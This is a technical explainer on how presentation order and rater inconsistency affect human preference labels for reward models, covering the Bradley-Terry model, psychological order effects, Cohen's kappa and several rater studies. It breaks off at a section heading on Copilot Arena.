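# Presentation Order and Rater Self-Consistency in Human Preference Data for Reward Models

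## How do human comparisons become a reward model, and where does order come in?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number, an estimate of how good a person would find the response. Developers use these scores to pick the best of several candidate answers, or in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to produce high-scoring text. To provide the training data for a reward model, raters, who are usually paid, read two responses to the same prompt and record which they prefer. The network then learns to produce scores that fit these choices, called labels. Some of the choices depend on which response came first on the screen, and raters who see the same pair again do not always pick the same response.

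### The comparison task

In *Lecture 8* of his RLHF course, Lambert gives a typical example in which the prompt asks for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. Response A rhymes neatly and ends with the ocean growing in the fish's heart. Response B rhymes loosely, mentions the folk belief that goldfish have a three-second memory, and hopes for fresh flakes or a castle. Neither poem is the correct answer, which is why developers ask people to choose. Readers who like tidy verse will choose A and those who like the memory joke will choose B, but many could choose differently on another day.

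The rating form limits what a rater can record. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), an NVIDIA dataset of over 40,000 comparisons, offered six grades, three in favor of each response, ranging from "slightly better" to "much better". Raters could also reject both responses as invalid, but they could not call a tie. Its predecessor, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), explained that forcing a choice discourages raters from staying neutral and makes them look harder at small differences. When a form allows ties, raters use them. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), where people compared answers for their own past ChatGPT queries, 148 of the 821 judgments that passed quality checks were "about the same". Without that option, those raters would have had to choose a response on some other basis.

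### From choices to scores

In practice, according to Lambert, almost everyone collapses the grades into "chosen" and "rejected" before training. The training objective then comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a formula of 1952 that statisticians also use to rank sports teams. If the reward model gives the two responses scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that a rater prefers response 1 is

P(response 1 preferred) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

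The logistic function σ turns any difference between two scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the probability, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Training reduces the loss, which for one label is −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

Suppose a half-trained reward model gives poem A a score of 1.2 and poem B a score of 0.2. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model gives A a 73% chance of being chosen. If the rater chose A, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the rater chose B, it is −ln 0.27, or 1.31. Training on a label also changes the gap between the scores, in proportion to the probability the model gave to the opposite choice. A label for A widens the gap in proportion to 0.27, and a label for B narrows it in proportion to 0.73. When 73% of labels favour A, these changes cancel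 and the gap stays at 1, so the gap represents the share of labels favouring A on a different scale.

Some developers keep the grades. In their 2024 work, Wang and colleagues tried two variants of the loss, with a strength m of 1, 2 or 3 for "slightly better", "better" and "much better". One subtracts m inside σ, which requires a wider gap for a stronger preference. The other multiplies the whole loss by m, as if a "much better" label had occurred three times. In models they trained from scratch, multiplying scored 92.7 on RewardBench, a test of reward models, while the plain loss and the subtracting version both scored 91.5. Statisticians had studied graded comparisons long before. *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data* (Agresti, 1992) described models for seven-step scales, and special cases of these models reduce to Bradley-Terry when the scale has only two options.

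### What the formula assumes about a label

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a label is a noisy reading of a fixed difference in quality. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) derive the model's formula from one set of assumptions: every response has a single true utility for its prompt, each rater perceives that utility with a personal bias, and the difference between a rater's biases for the two responses follows a logistic distribution. In this derivation, a rater who sees the same pair again always gives the same answer, because the only randomness is in which rater got the pair. Sun and colleagues add that the same formula also follows from stable scores and randomness in the act of comparison.

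These two accounts fit a dataset of single labels equally well. With a score gap of 1, both imply that 73% of labels favour A and that two raters agree on 61% of such pairs (0.73² + 0.27²). But in the first account raters never contradict themselves, while in the second they repeat their earlier choice only 61% of the time.

Ordinary preference data cannot be used to distinguish between them. As Sun and colleagues point out, a response in such data is typically compared with only one other response, once, whereas 130 models on a public chatbot leaderboard shared more than 1.7 million comparisons. Datasets with several raters per pair, such as the HelpSteer datasets, show how much raters differ from one another but not how consistent each rater is. Measuring that consistency requires asking the same person twice, and Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) note in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect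 Genuine Preferences* that in the most widely used RLHF datasets the same person rarely rates the same output again.

### Adding the slot

Most raters also see each pair in only one order. Let the margin d be the strength of a rater's preference for response 1 over response 2, measured as the log-odds of choosing response 1 when position has no effect. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the probability of choosing a response divided by the probability of not choosing it. When d is 0, the rater is equally likely to choose either response, and when d is 1, the odds are about 2.7 to 1 in favor of response 1. Let the position bias b be the amount that appearing first adds to a response's log-odds, which is negative for a rater who favors the second position. The rater chooses response 1 with probability σ(d + b) when it comes first and σ(d − b) when it comes second, where σ is the logistic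 function, which converts log-odds to a probability.

The extra term plays the same role as home advantage in sports. Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, gives the version that Davidson and Beaver published in 1977. In chess, a player's log-odds of winning are the difference in strength between the player and the opponent, plus α/2 if the player has the white pieces or minus α/2 if the player has black. The formula for comparing responses is the same, with responses in place of players and b in place of α/2.

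With an invented b of 0.3, the choices look like this:

| Margin d | Chooses response 1 when it comes first | Chooses response 1 when it comes second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57% | 43% |
| 0.2 | 62% | 48% |
| 1 | 79% | 67% |
| 3 | 96% | 94% |

The bias is the same in every row, but it shifts the choice by 14 or 15 percentage points when the responses are close in quality and by about 2 when one is plainly better. At d = 0.2, it changes which response the majority chooses.

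A standard reward model scores each response separately, so σ(r₁ − r₂) has no b term, and the model treats any effect of the slot as a difference in quality. Labels from a single order can be used to estimate only the sum d + b. Wang and colleagues faced this problem in the 2024 dataset, where raters preferred Response 2 slightly more often than Response 1. Raters may have favoured the response they read last, or stronger models may have written more of the second responses. With enough choices in both orders, the two effects can be separated, because the average of the two log-odds is d and half their difference is b.

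Using one b for all pairs is a simplification. Glickman objects to assuming a constant order effect in chess because strong players may exploit the white pieces better, although he found only weak evidence of this in 11,802 decisive games. A rater's b might similarly differ between a pair of one-line answers and a pair of essays.

### Slot, session and chance

Position bias depends on the order of the two responses within a pair. The order of tasks across a working session can also change judgments, and randomising which response comes first doesn't correct for that. During the re-annotation of texts for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), one annotator noticed that they scored texts as less subjective after a run of highly subjective ones. This is a single self-report about scores for individual texts, but something similar could happen in comparisons, where a mediocre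 answer may look better after ten bad ones. The order of questions can matter as well. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) cites an experiment in which raters who marked hate speech and offensive language on one screen found 40.0% of tweets offensive, against 33.8% under one ordering of the two tasks. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that such shifts within a rater distort preference labels systematically and persist through reward modelling.

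Raters can also be inconsistent at random. If each act of comparison is noisy, a rater with a margin of 1, no position bias and no memory of the first showing will choose differently on two identical showings 39% of the time. Such reversals still have some value as data. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak but measurable preference (d is about 1.1 in the notation above). They object to pooling this variation with answers from people who have no preference and with variation that follows the wording or presentation order.

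A rater can be shown the same pair again either in the same order (a repeat check) or with the two responses swapped (a swap check). If the rater's preference changes in a repeat check, position cannot be the cause. In a swap check, the change may come from position, from other pairs the rater saw in between, or from chance.

### Agreement with oneself and with others

Self-agreement is the share of repeated pairs on which the same rater prefers the same response. Between-rater agreement is the share of pairs on which different raters make the same choice. Researchers in language processing almost always report between-rater agreement if they report either. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers in the field and found 56 that measured self-agreement.

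Raters can have high self-agreement and still often disagree with each other. If half the raters always prefer neat rhyme and half always prefer the joke, each rater is perfectly consistent, but two raters picked at random agree only about half the time. Abercrombie and colleagues interpret high self-agreement with low between-rater agreement as a sign of subjectivity, and low values on both measures as a sign of ambiguous items or careless work.

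The reverse pattern, in which raters agree with each other but not with themselves, is harder to produce. If each rater has a fixed probability of choosing response 1 and every choice is an independent draw, average self-agreement cannot fall below average between-rater agreement. This need not hold if conditions change between a rater's two showings, as they do when the responses are swapped. In an extreme example, d = 0 and b = 2 for every rater. Two raters who see the pair in the same order then agree 79% of the time, because both lean toward the first slot. A rater who sees the pair again with the responses swapped picks the same response 21% of the time. High between-rater agreement on pairs shown in a fixed order can therefore result from a shared position bias.

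Abercrombie and colleagues found that self-agreement after two weeks was 74.2%, while agreement between raters was 66.7%. The 16 raters did four text-labelling tasks rather than comparing responses, and the researchers chose the items because earlier annotators had disagreed on them. The researchers could not infer the causes of disagreement from the two measures. Experts sorted the items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward, but these categories did not predict either kind of agreement, and the experts often disagreed about which category an item belonged in.

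### Cohen's kappa

Two people who flip coins agree on half of all pairs, so a raw figure of 74% sounds better than it is. Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, subtracts the agreement one would expect by chance. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, gives the definition as κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ), where Pₒ is the observed share of agreement and Pₑ the share expected from how often each party uses each category. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The two parties are usually two raters, but one rater on two occasions works just as well. Here is an invented repeat check on 100 pairs:

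| | Second time: chose first slot | Second time: chose second slot |
|---|---|---|
| **First time: chose first slot** | 40 | 10 |
| **First time: chose second slot** | 10 | 40 |

The rater made the same choice on 80 pairs, so Pₒ is 0.80. She chose the response in each slot half the time on both occasions, so Pₑ is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and κ is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60.

Suppose another rater chose the first slot both times for 75 pairs, chose the second slot both times for 5, and changed on 20, ten in each direction. Self-agreement is again 80%, but this rater chose the first slot 85% of the time, which raises Pₑ to 0.745 and lowers κ to 0.22. James describes low kappa alongside high raw agreement as the "kappa paradox", and some researchers use other coefficients to avoid it. The drop is useful here because it shows how much of the consistency a habit of picking the first slot could produce.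 The drop also depends on how the choices are coded. If an analyst randomly labels the two responses in each pair X and Y and tabulates the same choices by label, each label wins about half the time and κ returns to roughly 0.60.

Agreement on graded scales should be measured with weighted kappa, which counts near misses as partial agreement. Wang and colleagues found a weighted kappa of 0.489 between raters on the raw grades in their 2024 dataset, and 0.878 after removing outlying labels and contested pairs. Weighted kappa is less suited to Bradley-Terry training, because it penalizes a change from "Response 1 is slightly better" to "Response 2 is slightly better" only lightly, even though that change reverses the chosen and rejected responses in the loss.

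## Why would the order of two responses change a person's choice?

The position bias b measures how far the slot shifts a rater's choice, but not why. Psychologists have proposed several causes, though most of their evidence comes from studies of clothes, wine, music and survey questions rather than model responses. Some of these causes favour the first item and others the second. They may operate at the same time, in which case b measures only their net effect.

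### Identical stockings

Experiments with identical items give the clearest evidence of an order effect, because d is 0 and quality can't explain a preference. In a consumer survey in the 1970s, the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. All four pairs were the same, but people chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and virtually everyone denied that it had mattered when asked directly.

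Nisbett and Wilson did not know the cause. They guessed that people had carried over the habit of "shopping around", holding off on the garments they see early in case something better follows. They also conceded that some people may have denied the influence of position to avoid looking foolish. Whether or not those denials were sincere, asking raters to explain their choices is a poor way to detect position bias. Wu found in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) that raters may not notice when they are defending a response they had rejected.

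### Primacy

A primacy effect is an advantage for whatever a person encounters first. One explanation is that people treat the first response as the standard and choose the second only if it is better, so they choose the first when the two are equally good.

The best test of this is a wine-tasting study by Mantonakis, Rodero and colleagues, *Order in Choice Effects of Serial Position on Preferences*. People tasted two to five samples, one at a time, and then named a favourite. They expected different wines, but every sample was the same. Of the 32 people who tasted two samples, about 70% preferred the first. The reported test statistic corresponds to 22 people, which gives a b of about 0.79. With so few tasters, the 95% confidence interval for the share choosing the first sample runs from roughly 51% to 82%, so the bias could be slight or very strong.

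In the longer sequences, the last wine also did well. Mantonakis and colleagues explain this with a simple rule in which tasters compare each new wine with their current favourite and prefer the new one 30% of the time. The first of five wines has to remain the favourite through four comparisons, which has a 0.7⁴, or 24%, chance of happening. The fifth wine has to be preferred in only one, so its chance is 30%. A bias towards the current favourite can therefore help the last item in a long series, although with two items it only helps the first. The advantage for the last wine appeared mainly among people who knew about wine, and the researchers suggest that the others stopped comparing carefully as the samples accumulated.

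The favoured position varies across other long tastings. *In the real world people prefer their last whisky when tasting options* analysed 136 tastings of seven whiskies and found that the last one most often became the favourite, even after accounting for age and alcohol content. But *Serial Position Bias Among Experts* (Reimão, Sabbadini and Rego, 2025) found that judges on *The Great British Bake Off* favoured the first dish in blind tastings.

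### Recency and the time-order error

A recency effect is an advantage for the later item. The usual explanation is that the second response is fresher in the rater's memory when they decide. Gustav Fechner, a founder of experimental psychology, noticed in 1860 that people comparing two stimuli in succession tend to misjudge one relative to the other, even when the two are equal. Psychologists call this the time-order error.

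Hellström, in *Time-Order Effects for Aesthetic Preference*, explains the error with a model in which the two items have different weights in the comparison. If both items have quality q, the advantage of the first is

k(s₁ − s₂)(q − q₀),

where s₁ and s₂ are the weights of the first and second items, q₀ is a reference level, and k sets the scale. When the memory of the first item has faded, the person partly replaces it with the reference level, so s₁ is smaller than s₂.

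Suppose k is 1, s₁ is 0.8, s₂ is 1, and the result is in log-odds. If both responses are 2 units above the reference level, the first has an advantage of −0.4, and the rater picks the second 60% of the time. If both are 2 units below, the advantage is +0.4, and the rater picks the first 60% of the time. Fading memory makes the first response seem more ordinary, so a good response seems worse and a bad one seems better. Hellström cites a 1967 study by Koh that found the same pattern in music, with listeners preferring the second of two equally pleasant excerpts and the first of two equally unpleasant ones.

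In Hellström's own experiment, 32 students compared colour patterns shown for a tenth of a second each. They judged 80 pairs, with every pairing in both orders. The second pattern had significantly more weight in their choices (p = 0.021), but the overall shift towards it was not significant (p = 0.085). In an experiment with 30 listeners and short jingles, the second jingle also had significantly more weight (p = 0.010), and the overall shift was again not significant (p = 0.349). The evidence is therefore stronger for unequal weights than for a general preference for the second item. Opposite biases on good and bad pairs could average out, so an estimate of b from a whole dataset could be nearly zero even if order affects individual choices.

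The order of words in a question can have much larger effects. Hellström describes a survey by Wänke and colleagues in which 35% of students found tennis more exciting than soccer when the question named tennis first, and 77% did when it named soccer first. The effect reversed when students compared their teachers, with 55% finding male teachers more empathic when the question named male teachers first and 12% when it named female teachers first. Wänke suggested that people start with the features of the option named first and check whether the other option shares them. This explains why order matters, but not why tennis did better when named second and male teachers did better when named first. Hellström's formula can produce the reversal if students generally liked sports and disliked teachers, but he assumed this rather than measuring it.

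### Satisficing and reading fatigue

Satisficing means accepting an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. *Annotation Sensitivity* describes it as a common shortcut survey respondents take to save effort. A satisficing rater might read the first response, find it adequate, and only glance at the second. This would produce a primacy effect, which should grow when responses are long or raters are tired.

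The available experiments offer little support for satisficing as the explanation. Mantonakis and colleagues gave it as one reason to expect primacy, but they did not vary how much effort the tasters had to make. In the sets of two and three wines, primacy was stronger among knowledgeable tasters, whom the researchers considered more persistent. An experiment on choosing favourite artworks, *Order effects in choice are selectively modulated by cognitive load*, found signs that natural fatigue and a distracting task between the pictures both weaken primacy. If satisficing caused primacy, fatigue should strengthen it. The result fits a memory explanation better, because a distracted or tired viewer may remember the first picture less well.

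Satisficing could still matter more for raters than for people choosing art or wine, because reading a second long answer can take minutes, while looking at one more picture takes seconds. None of these experiments tested that.

Raters can also tire halfway through a pair. A rater who skims the second response has less information about it, and in Hellström's model this would lower s₂ instead of s₁. The rater would then underrate a good second response and might miss the faults of a bad one. If so, long responses could reverse the bias that fading memory produces.

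### Side by side, stacked or one at a time

When two responses appear side by side, the rater can look back at either one, so memory should matter less. Raters who read from left to right see the left response first, so it would get any advantage from primacy or satisficing. The habit of shopping around would favour the right response, as it may have done with the stockings.

In a stacked layout, a long first response may be off the screen when the rater finishes the second. That should give the second response more weight, unless the rater doesn't scroll far enough to read it properly. Showing one response at a time makes the rater rely most on memory. But the wine tasters also relied on memory and preferred the first sample, so this layout does not necessarily favor the second response.

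The time between two responses may matter as much as their arrangement. In *Comparison is not just subtraction*, Hellström found order errors in both simultaneous and successive comparisons of simple stimuli. When people compared the lengths of lines or the loudness of tones in succession, the first stimulus had more weight after short gaps and the second had more weight after longer ones. If this carries over to text, a longer delay between responses would increase the influence of the second.

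Designers of rating interfaces have little direct evidence on layout. In *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023) had six trained raters judge summaries in two interfaces. Average kappa between raters was 0.59 in the old interface and 0.46 in the new one, which let them highlight matching words. However, the raters had used the old interface for six months, and in the new one they ranked several summaries instead of choosing one. The study did not vary the order or arrangement of the summaries.

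### Effects that build up over a session

Session order effects come from earlier tasks and can push ratings in opposite directions. In a contrast effect, a good item makes the next one look worse. In assimilation, the rater anchors on the previous score and gives the next item a similar one. A rater may also commit the gambler's fallacy and expect the answers to alternate more often than they do.

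Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, tested for sequence effects by predicting each answer from the worker's previous answer and a reference answer, such as an expert's. If the previous answer still improves the prediction when the reference answer is included, the worker's judgment depends on the sequence. In the task most like a response comparison, workers saw two events and judged which had happened first. Among workers who matched the experts at least 60% of the time, the coefficient for the previous answer was −0.567. This means the odds of giving an answer were 0.57 times as high when the worker had just given that answer as when they had just given the other one, enough to turn a 50% chance into 36%. A contrast effect or the gambler's fallacy could explain this. If raters behave similarly when they compare responses, a rater who has just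 picked the left-hand response will be more inclined to pick the right-hand one in the next pair.

Scores for machine translations moved the other way, toward the previous score. A translation scored 0.18 standard deviations higher after a high-scoring translation than after a low-scoring one. Averaging the scores of 15 workers reduced the gap only to 0.12, because they had all seen the translations in the same order. Among reliable workers, the influence of the previous score fell by about two thirds between the first and last third of a 100-item task, which suggests that they were still settling on a standard at the beginning. Mathur and colleagues recommend giving each worker a separate random order, which turns the shared bias into independent noise.

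Comparisons offer some protection against drifting standards. If a run of bad answers makes both responses in the next pair look better by the same amount, d does not change. But d does change if the drift concerns a quality that only one response has. For example, a rater who grows tired of long answers will increasingly favour the shorter response in each pair.

Beck and colleagues, who ran the 2022 experiment comparing one screen with two for hate speech and offensive language, also varied which question came first. *Annotation Sensitivity* adds a larger experiment, in which 917 people judged tweets. Each person answered two questions about every tweet, one about hate speech and one about offensive language:

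| Experiment | Question | Share marked "yes" when asked first | Share marked "yes" when asked second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, on separate screens | Hate speech | 46.6% | 39.3% |
| 2022, on separate screens | Offensive language | 33.8% | 35.4% |
| Larger experiment, on separate screens | Hate speech | 29.6% | 28.2% |
| Larger experiment, on separate screens | Offensive language | 58.5% | 58.8% |
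| Larger experiment, in blocks of up to 50 tweets | Hate speech | 33.5% | 31.8% |
| Larger experiment, in blocks of up to 50 tweets | Offensive language | 59.0% | 54.4% |

In the 2022 study, people found hate speech 7.3 percentage points less often when the question about it came second. In the larger experiment, the difference was only 1.4 points. How often people found offensive language hardly changed in either study, except when they answered one question for a whole block of tweets before starting on the other. Fatigue may have caused the drop in the second block. Beck's dissertation, *Improving Annotation Quality* (2025), also reports that people became slightly less likely to mark statements as hateful or offensive as the task went on.

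### The rater state proposal

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* extends the idea of session effects to a rater's emotional condition. It hypothesizes that raters under sustained strain, for example from reading about abuse or self-harm, increasingly prefer responses that immediately acknowledge feelings and validate the user without reservation. The shift would favor these responses whether they appeared first or second.

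The core of the proposal is a short formula. Let p₀ be the probability that a rater in an ordinary state prefers a given response, δ the change in that probability under strain, and f the share of labels that strained raters produce. The average probability in the data is then

p₀ + fδ.

With f at 0.20 and δ at 0.15, a pair that would have split evenly splits 53% to 47%, and a reward model that fits this split exactly scores the favoured response about 0.12 higher. More labels do not remove the shift if strain keeps pushing choices in the same direction. Shared working conditions would also make raters less independent, though this would not change the 3-point shift. In one calculation, 1,000 raters who work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters.

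All of these values are illustrative. The proposal contains no measurements of raters' states or preferences, and its evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation, which is related work. Only one of its five predictions directly concerns raters, namely that their preference for validating responses should rise with cumulative exposure to distressing content. Testing this would require company records that link each label to a rater and the rater's earlier tasks. The planned pilot would instead compare three public versions of a language model on 200 prompts. It could show whether the proposed measures of emotional style are reliable, but not whether raters' states caused any difference between the versions.

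### Why close pairs should be the most vulnerable

A fixed b changes a rater's choice most when d is near 0, because the logistic function is steepest there. For small b, moving a response from the second slot to the first raises its chance of being chosen by approximately

2b × σ(d) × (1 − σ(d)).

The product σ(d) × (1 − σ(d)) is 0.25 when the margin d is 0 and only 0.045 when d is 3. With the bias of 0.79 estimated from the wine experiment, reversing the order would change the probability of choosing an item from 69% to 31% if the two items were identical, but only from 98% to 90% for the better item if d were 3.

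Order has the greatest effect on close pairs under any mechanism that shifts a comparison of both responses, whether the shift comes from a standard set by the first response, fresher memory of the second or a choice made on the previous pair. This is also true in Hellström's model, where the shift b depends on the average quality of the two responses rather than the difference between them, so the effect is still greatest for close pairs at any given average quality. The same pattern occurs if the rater satisfices by keeping the first response unless there is a definite reason to abandon it, because a large difference in quality gives the rater that reason.

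Skipping the second response would not explain an order effect that shrinks as the margin between the responses grows. Suppose a rater chooses whichever response comes first, without reading the other, on 10% of pairs and judges the rest without bias. At a margin of 0, she chooses response 1 55% of the time when it comes first and 45% when it comes second. At a margin of 3 in its favor, she chooses it 96% and 86% of the time. The difference stays at 10 points until the worse response is so poor that, when it comes first, she reads the other one too.

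The evidence mostly agrees with the prediction, though indirectly. People showed strong preferences among identical stockings and among identical wines. Nisbett and Wilson also found a position effect among 378 people who judged four different nightgowns. They described only the stockings effect as "quite large" and gave no ratio for the nightgowns, so the two effects cannot be compared precisely. *Annotation Sensitivity* cites survey research in which wording and order affected opinions more than reports of fact. In Mathur and colleagues' translation data, the previous item most affected the workers whose scores tracked quality least, with a coefficient of 0.192 compared with 0.030 for good workers. However, this compares different people, and careless workers may differ in other ways.

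None of these studies measured how an order effect changes as the margin grows. Measuring this would require pairs with a range of margins, each shown in both orders. If b is fixed, its effect on choices would nearly disappear when the margin is large. A large order effect on those pairs would suggest that some raters had not read both responses.

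## How strong is position bias in human comparisons of model responses?

The stockings in Nisbett and Wilson's study were identical, so any uneven split in people's choices had to come from something other than quality. Two model responses almost always differ, so a count of votes by position can reflect quality as well as position bias. Few recent figures separate the two, and those that do range from no visible position bias to a very strong one.

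### What a slot's share of the votes measures

A rater chooses the first response with log-odds d + b, where d here is the quality margin in favour of that response and b is the bias toward the first slot. If the order is random, a margin of any given size is as likely to favour the first response as the second. Differences in quality therefore cancel over many pairs, and b is positive if raters choose the first response more than 50% of the time. If the order isn't random, that share reflects both d and b.

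Even with random assignment, the first slot's share of wins tends to understate the bias. Suppose b is 0.3 for every pair. If the responses are equally good, the first slot wins 57% of the time. If one response is better by a margin of 3, the first slot wins 96% of the time when it holds the better response and 6% when it holds the worse one, which averages to 51%. Converting that average back to log-odds gives about 0.05 instead of 0.3. A dataset with many lopsided pairs can therefore show almost no position bias even when the raters are biased.

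Random order can also leave an imbalance in a small sample. *PerSo* (2026), a test of how well language models understand persuasion, randomised the display order of two persuaders, but the right answer was in the second position in most of the examples that its human annotators saw. An annotator who answered every question correctly would have seemed to favour the second position, and the paper advises caution in interpreting the human figures.

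Randomising after people have voted causes the opposite problem. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, combined 27,734 comparisons from three public datasets and randomly labelled the responses in each pair A and B. People had already voted on the responses in the order the original websites showed them, so A's share of the human votes must be near 50%, however biased the voters were. The relabelling is reasonable for finding the features that people and models prefer, which was the researchers' purpose, but it erases any evidence of human position bias.

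### The gap in HelpSteer2-Preference

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang and colleagues) reports that raters preferred Response 2 in 41.6% of tasks and Response 1 in 36.5%. In the remaining 22%, the raters' average grade rounded to zero. Among the decided tasks, the log-odds in favour of Response 2 are ln(41.6 / 36.5), or about 0.13. If position caused the whole gap, b would be about −0.13, and the second of two evenly matched responses would win 53% of the time.

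The gap of 5.1 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, since it covers roughly 9,100 tasks and is more than five times its standard error. However, the figure is based on the combined judgment of three raters per task, after Wang and colleagues had excluded outlying grades, and combining judgments exaggerates a bias that raters share. If each of three raters picks the second response 52% of the time on an evenly matched pair, the majority picks it 53% of the time.

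The bigger problem, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge, is that stronger models may have filled the second slot more often. A small imbalance could produce the entire gap without any position bias. For example, a model that wins 75% of its comparisons would produce it if it had filled the second slot in 57% of pairs.

The dataset also contains separate helpfulness scores, but they can't be used to tell whether the second responses were better or raters were more impressed by whatever they had read last. Response 2 had the higher score in 39.3% of tasks and Response 1 in 33.9%, a gap about the same size as the one in preferences. Either explanation would produce this gap, because raters gave the scores just before they stated a preference, with both responses in front of them.

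Most of the lead for Response 2 comes from the mildest grade. Raters found Response 2 "slightly better" in 18.5% of tasks and Response 1 "slightly better" in 14.8%, which accounts for 3.7 of the 5.1 points. Within that grade, the log-odds of favouring Response 2 are 0.22. The other 1.4 points can be divided between "better" and "much better" using the average grade, which was 0.0649 on a scale from −3 to 3, where positive numbers favour Response 2. A one-point gap adds 0.01 to this average in "slightly better", 0.02 in "better" and 0.03 in "much better". Gaps of 3.7 points in "slightly better" and 1.4 in "better" add up to 0.065, so the gap in "much better" is about zero, give or take 0.3 points for rounding.

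We would expect this pattern if position had little effect beyond near-ties. It is harder to explain by stronger models in the second slot, since a stronger model should win some comparisons by a wide margin. But if the models were close in quality, their differences might have appeared mostly as slight preferences. Assuming that any imbalance between the models also favoured the second slot, −0.13 is best treated as a rough upper limit on the average lean toward that slot caused by position.

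### Choosing the same slot twice

A swap check shows the rater each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, so it works without knowing which models filled which slot. The rater picks either the same response twice or the same slot twice. Picking the same slot twice does not necessarily indicate position bias, because it can also happen by chance.

A rater with no position bias can still pick the same slot both times when she judges a pair in both orders. If she picks the better response 80% of the time and her two judgments are independent, she has a 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%, chance of picking the first slot twice. This happens when she chooses the better response when it comes first and the worse response when that comes first. She is equally likely to pick the second slot twice, so she picks the same slot both times on 32% of pairs.

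A position bias makes the two kinds of same-slot result unequal. Let p₁ be the chance that a rater chooses response 1 when it comes first, and p₂ the chance that she chooses it when it comes second. If she judges each showing afresh, she picks the first slot twice with probability p₁(1 − p₂) and the second slot twice with probability (1 − p₁)p₂. The odds corresponding to p₁ are e^(d+b) and those corresponding to p₂ are e^(d−b), so

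(share of pairs with first slot twice) / (share of pairs with second slot twice) = e^(2b).

Because the margin d cancels out, pairs with very different margins can go into the same calculation, and half the logarithm of the ratio still gives b, provided b is the same for all of them. The difference between the two shares, p₁ − p₂, is the number of percentage points by which appearing first raises a response's chance of being chosen.

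Some invented raters illustrate the difference between the total and the imbalance:

| Rater | Same response twice | First slot twice | Second slot twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Picks the better response 80% of the time, b = 0 | 68% | 16% | 16% |
| Has the same margin as the 80% rater, b = 0.5 | 65% | 25% | 9% |
| Has a margin of 3, b = 0.5 | 90% | 7% | 3% |

With a bias of 0.5, the 80% rater picks the same slot in both orders on 35% of pairs, up only slightly from 32%. But on those pairs, she now picks the first slot almost three times as often as the second. The rater with a margin of 3 has the same bias but picks the same slot in both orders on only 10% of pairs, far less often than the unbiased rater in the second row.

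### Swapped pairs with human raters

Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, ran an experiment of this kind with 75 crowd workers. They split the workers into 25 groups of three and gave each group one question, such as whether basil is safe from vitamin D poisoning. Each worker judged 15 pairs of model answers to that question in both orders, for a total of 1,125 swapped pairs. Separate buttons revealed System A's and System B's answers, and workers were told to open A first. They then chose the more coherent answer, given the question and a reference answer, and could not call a tie.

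The human workers' order-bias score was 0.20, meaning that they chose one particular slot both times on an average of 20% of pairs. Koo and colleagues say they show the "worst performance", which presumably means the larger of the two same-slot shares. Their benchmark counts an evaluator as biased if it exceeds the rates from a simulation of random choices, which picked the first slot twice on 24% of pairs and the second slot twice on 25%. The workers did not exceed these thresholds.

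The threshold is the score of someone who flips a coin, so the workers could score below it and still be biased. Raters who notice differences in quality will usually fall below it, whatever their position bias. Estimating the bias also requires the share for the other slot, which is missing. If that share was also 20%, the workers had no position bias and picked their preferred answer about 72% of the time. If it was 10%, their b was 0.35 in one direction or the other. The score still limits the average effect, because the difference between the two shares cannot exceed 20 percentage points.

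Some of the language models that Koo and colleagues tested as judges had a far stronger position bias. One of them, Baize, chose whichever response came second in both orders on 95% of pairs. More recent models usually choose the two positions more evenly, and 12 of the 15 in *PerSo* chose the first option between 45% and 58% of the time.

*PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024), a larger human study, found no particular lean toward Response A or Response B across 21,690 comparisons. Native speakers of ten Indian languages judged pairs of model responses on their smartphones. Three people judged each pair, and each recorded a spoken reason for the choice. Every model appeared equally often in each position, so a stronger model could not skew the results by appearing more often on one side.

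In these comparisons, Watts and colleagues repeated about 1,970 pairs with the responses swapped. The verdict stayed the same on more than 90% of them, on average, and the researchers concluded that position bias was very low. This conclusion fairly describes the verdicts, because fewer than 10% changed and position cannot have decided more than that. But the consistency figure is a weak measure of b. At a margin of 3, it would be 91.0% for raters with no bias and 90.6% for raters with a b of 0.3.

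The study probably contained many pairs with large margins, because it matched every model against every other. GPT-4o was consistently among the best, while Llama-2 7B and two other small models were at the bottom in every language. The "verdict" is also presumably the majority vote of the three raters, which would be steadier than a single rater's choice.

Raters could also call a tie, which *HelpSteer2-Preference* did not allow, and they often did. When both responses contained made-up information, they named a winner in only 53% of cases. If position mainly decides the choice when two responses seem about equally good, a tie option would remove many of the choices in which position bias could appear. The two studies differ in too many other ways for a comparison to test this, but an experimenter could test it by giving only half the raters a tie option.

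### Copilot Arena and the cost of choosing second

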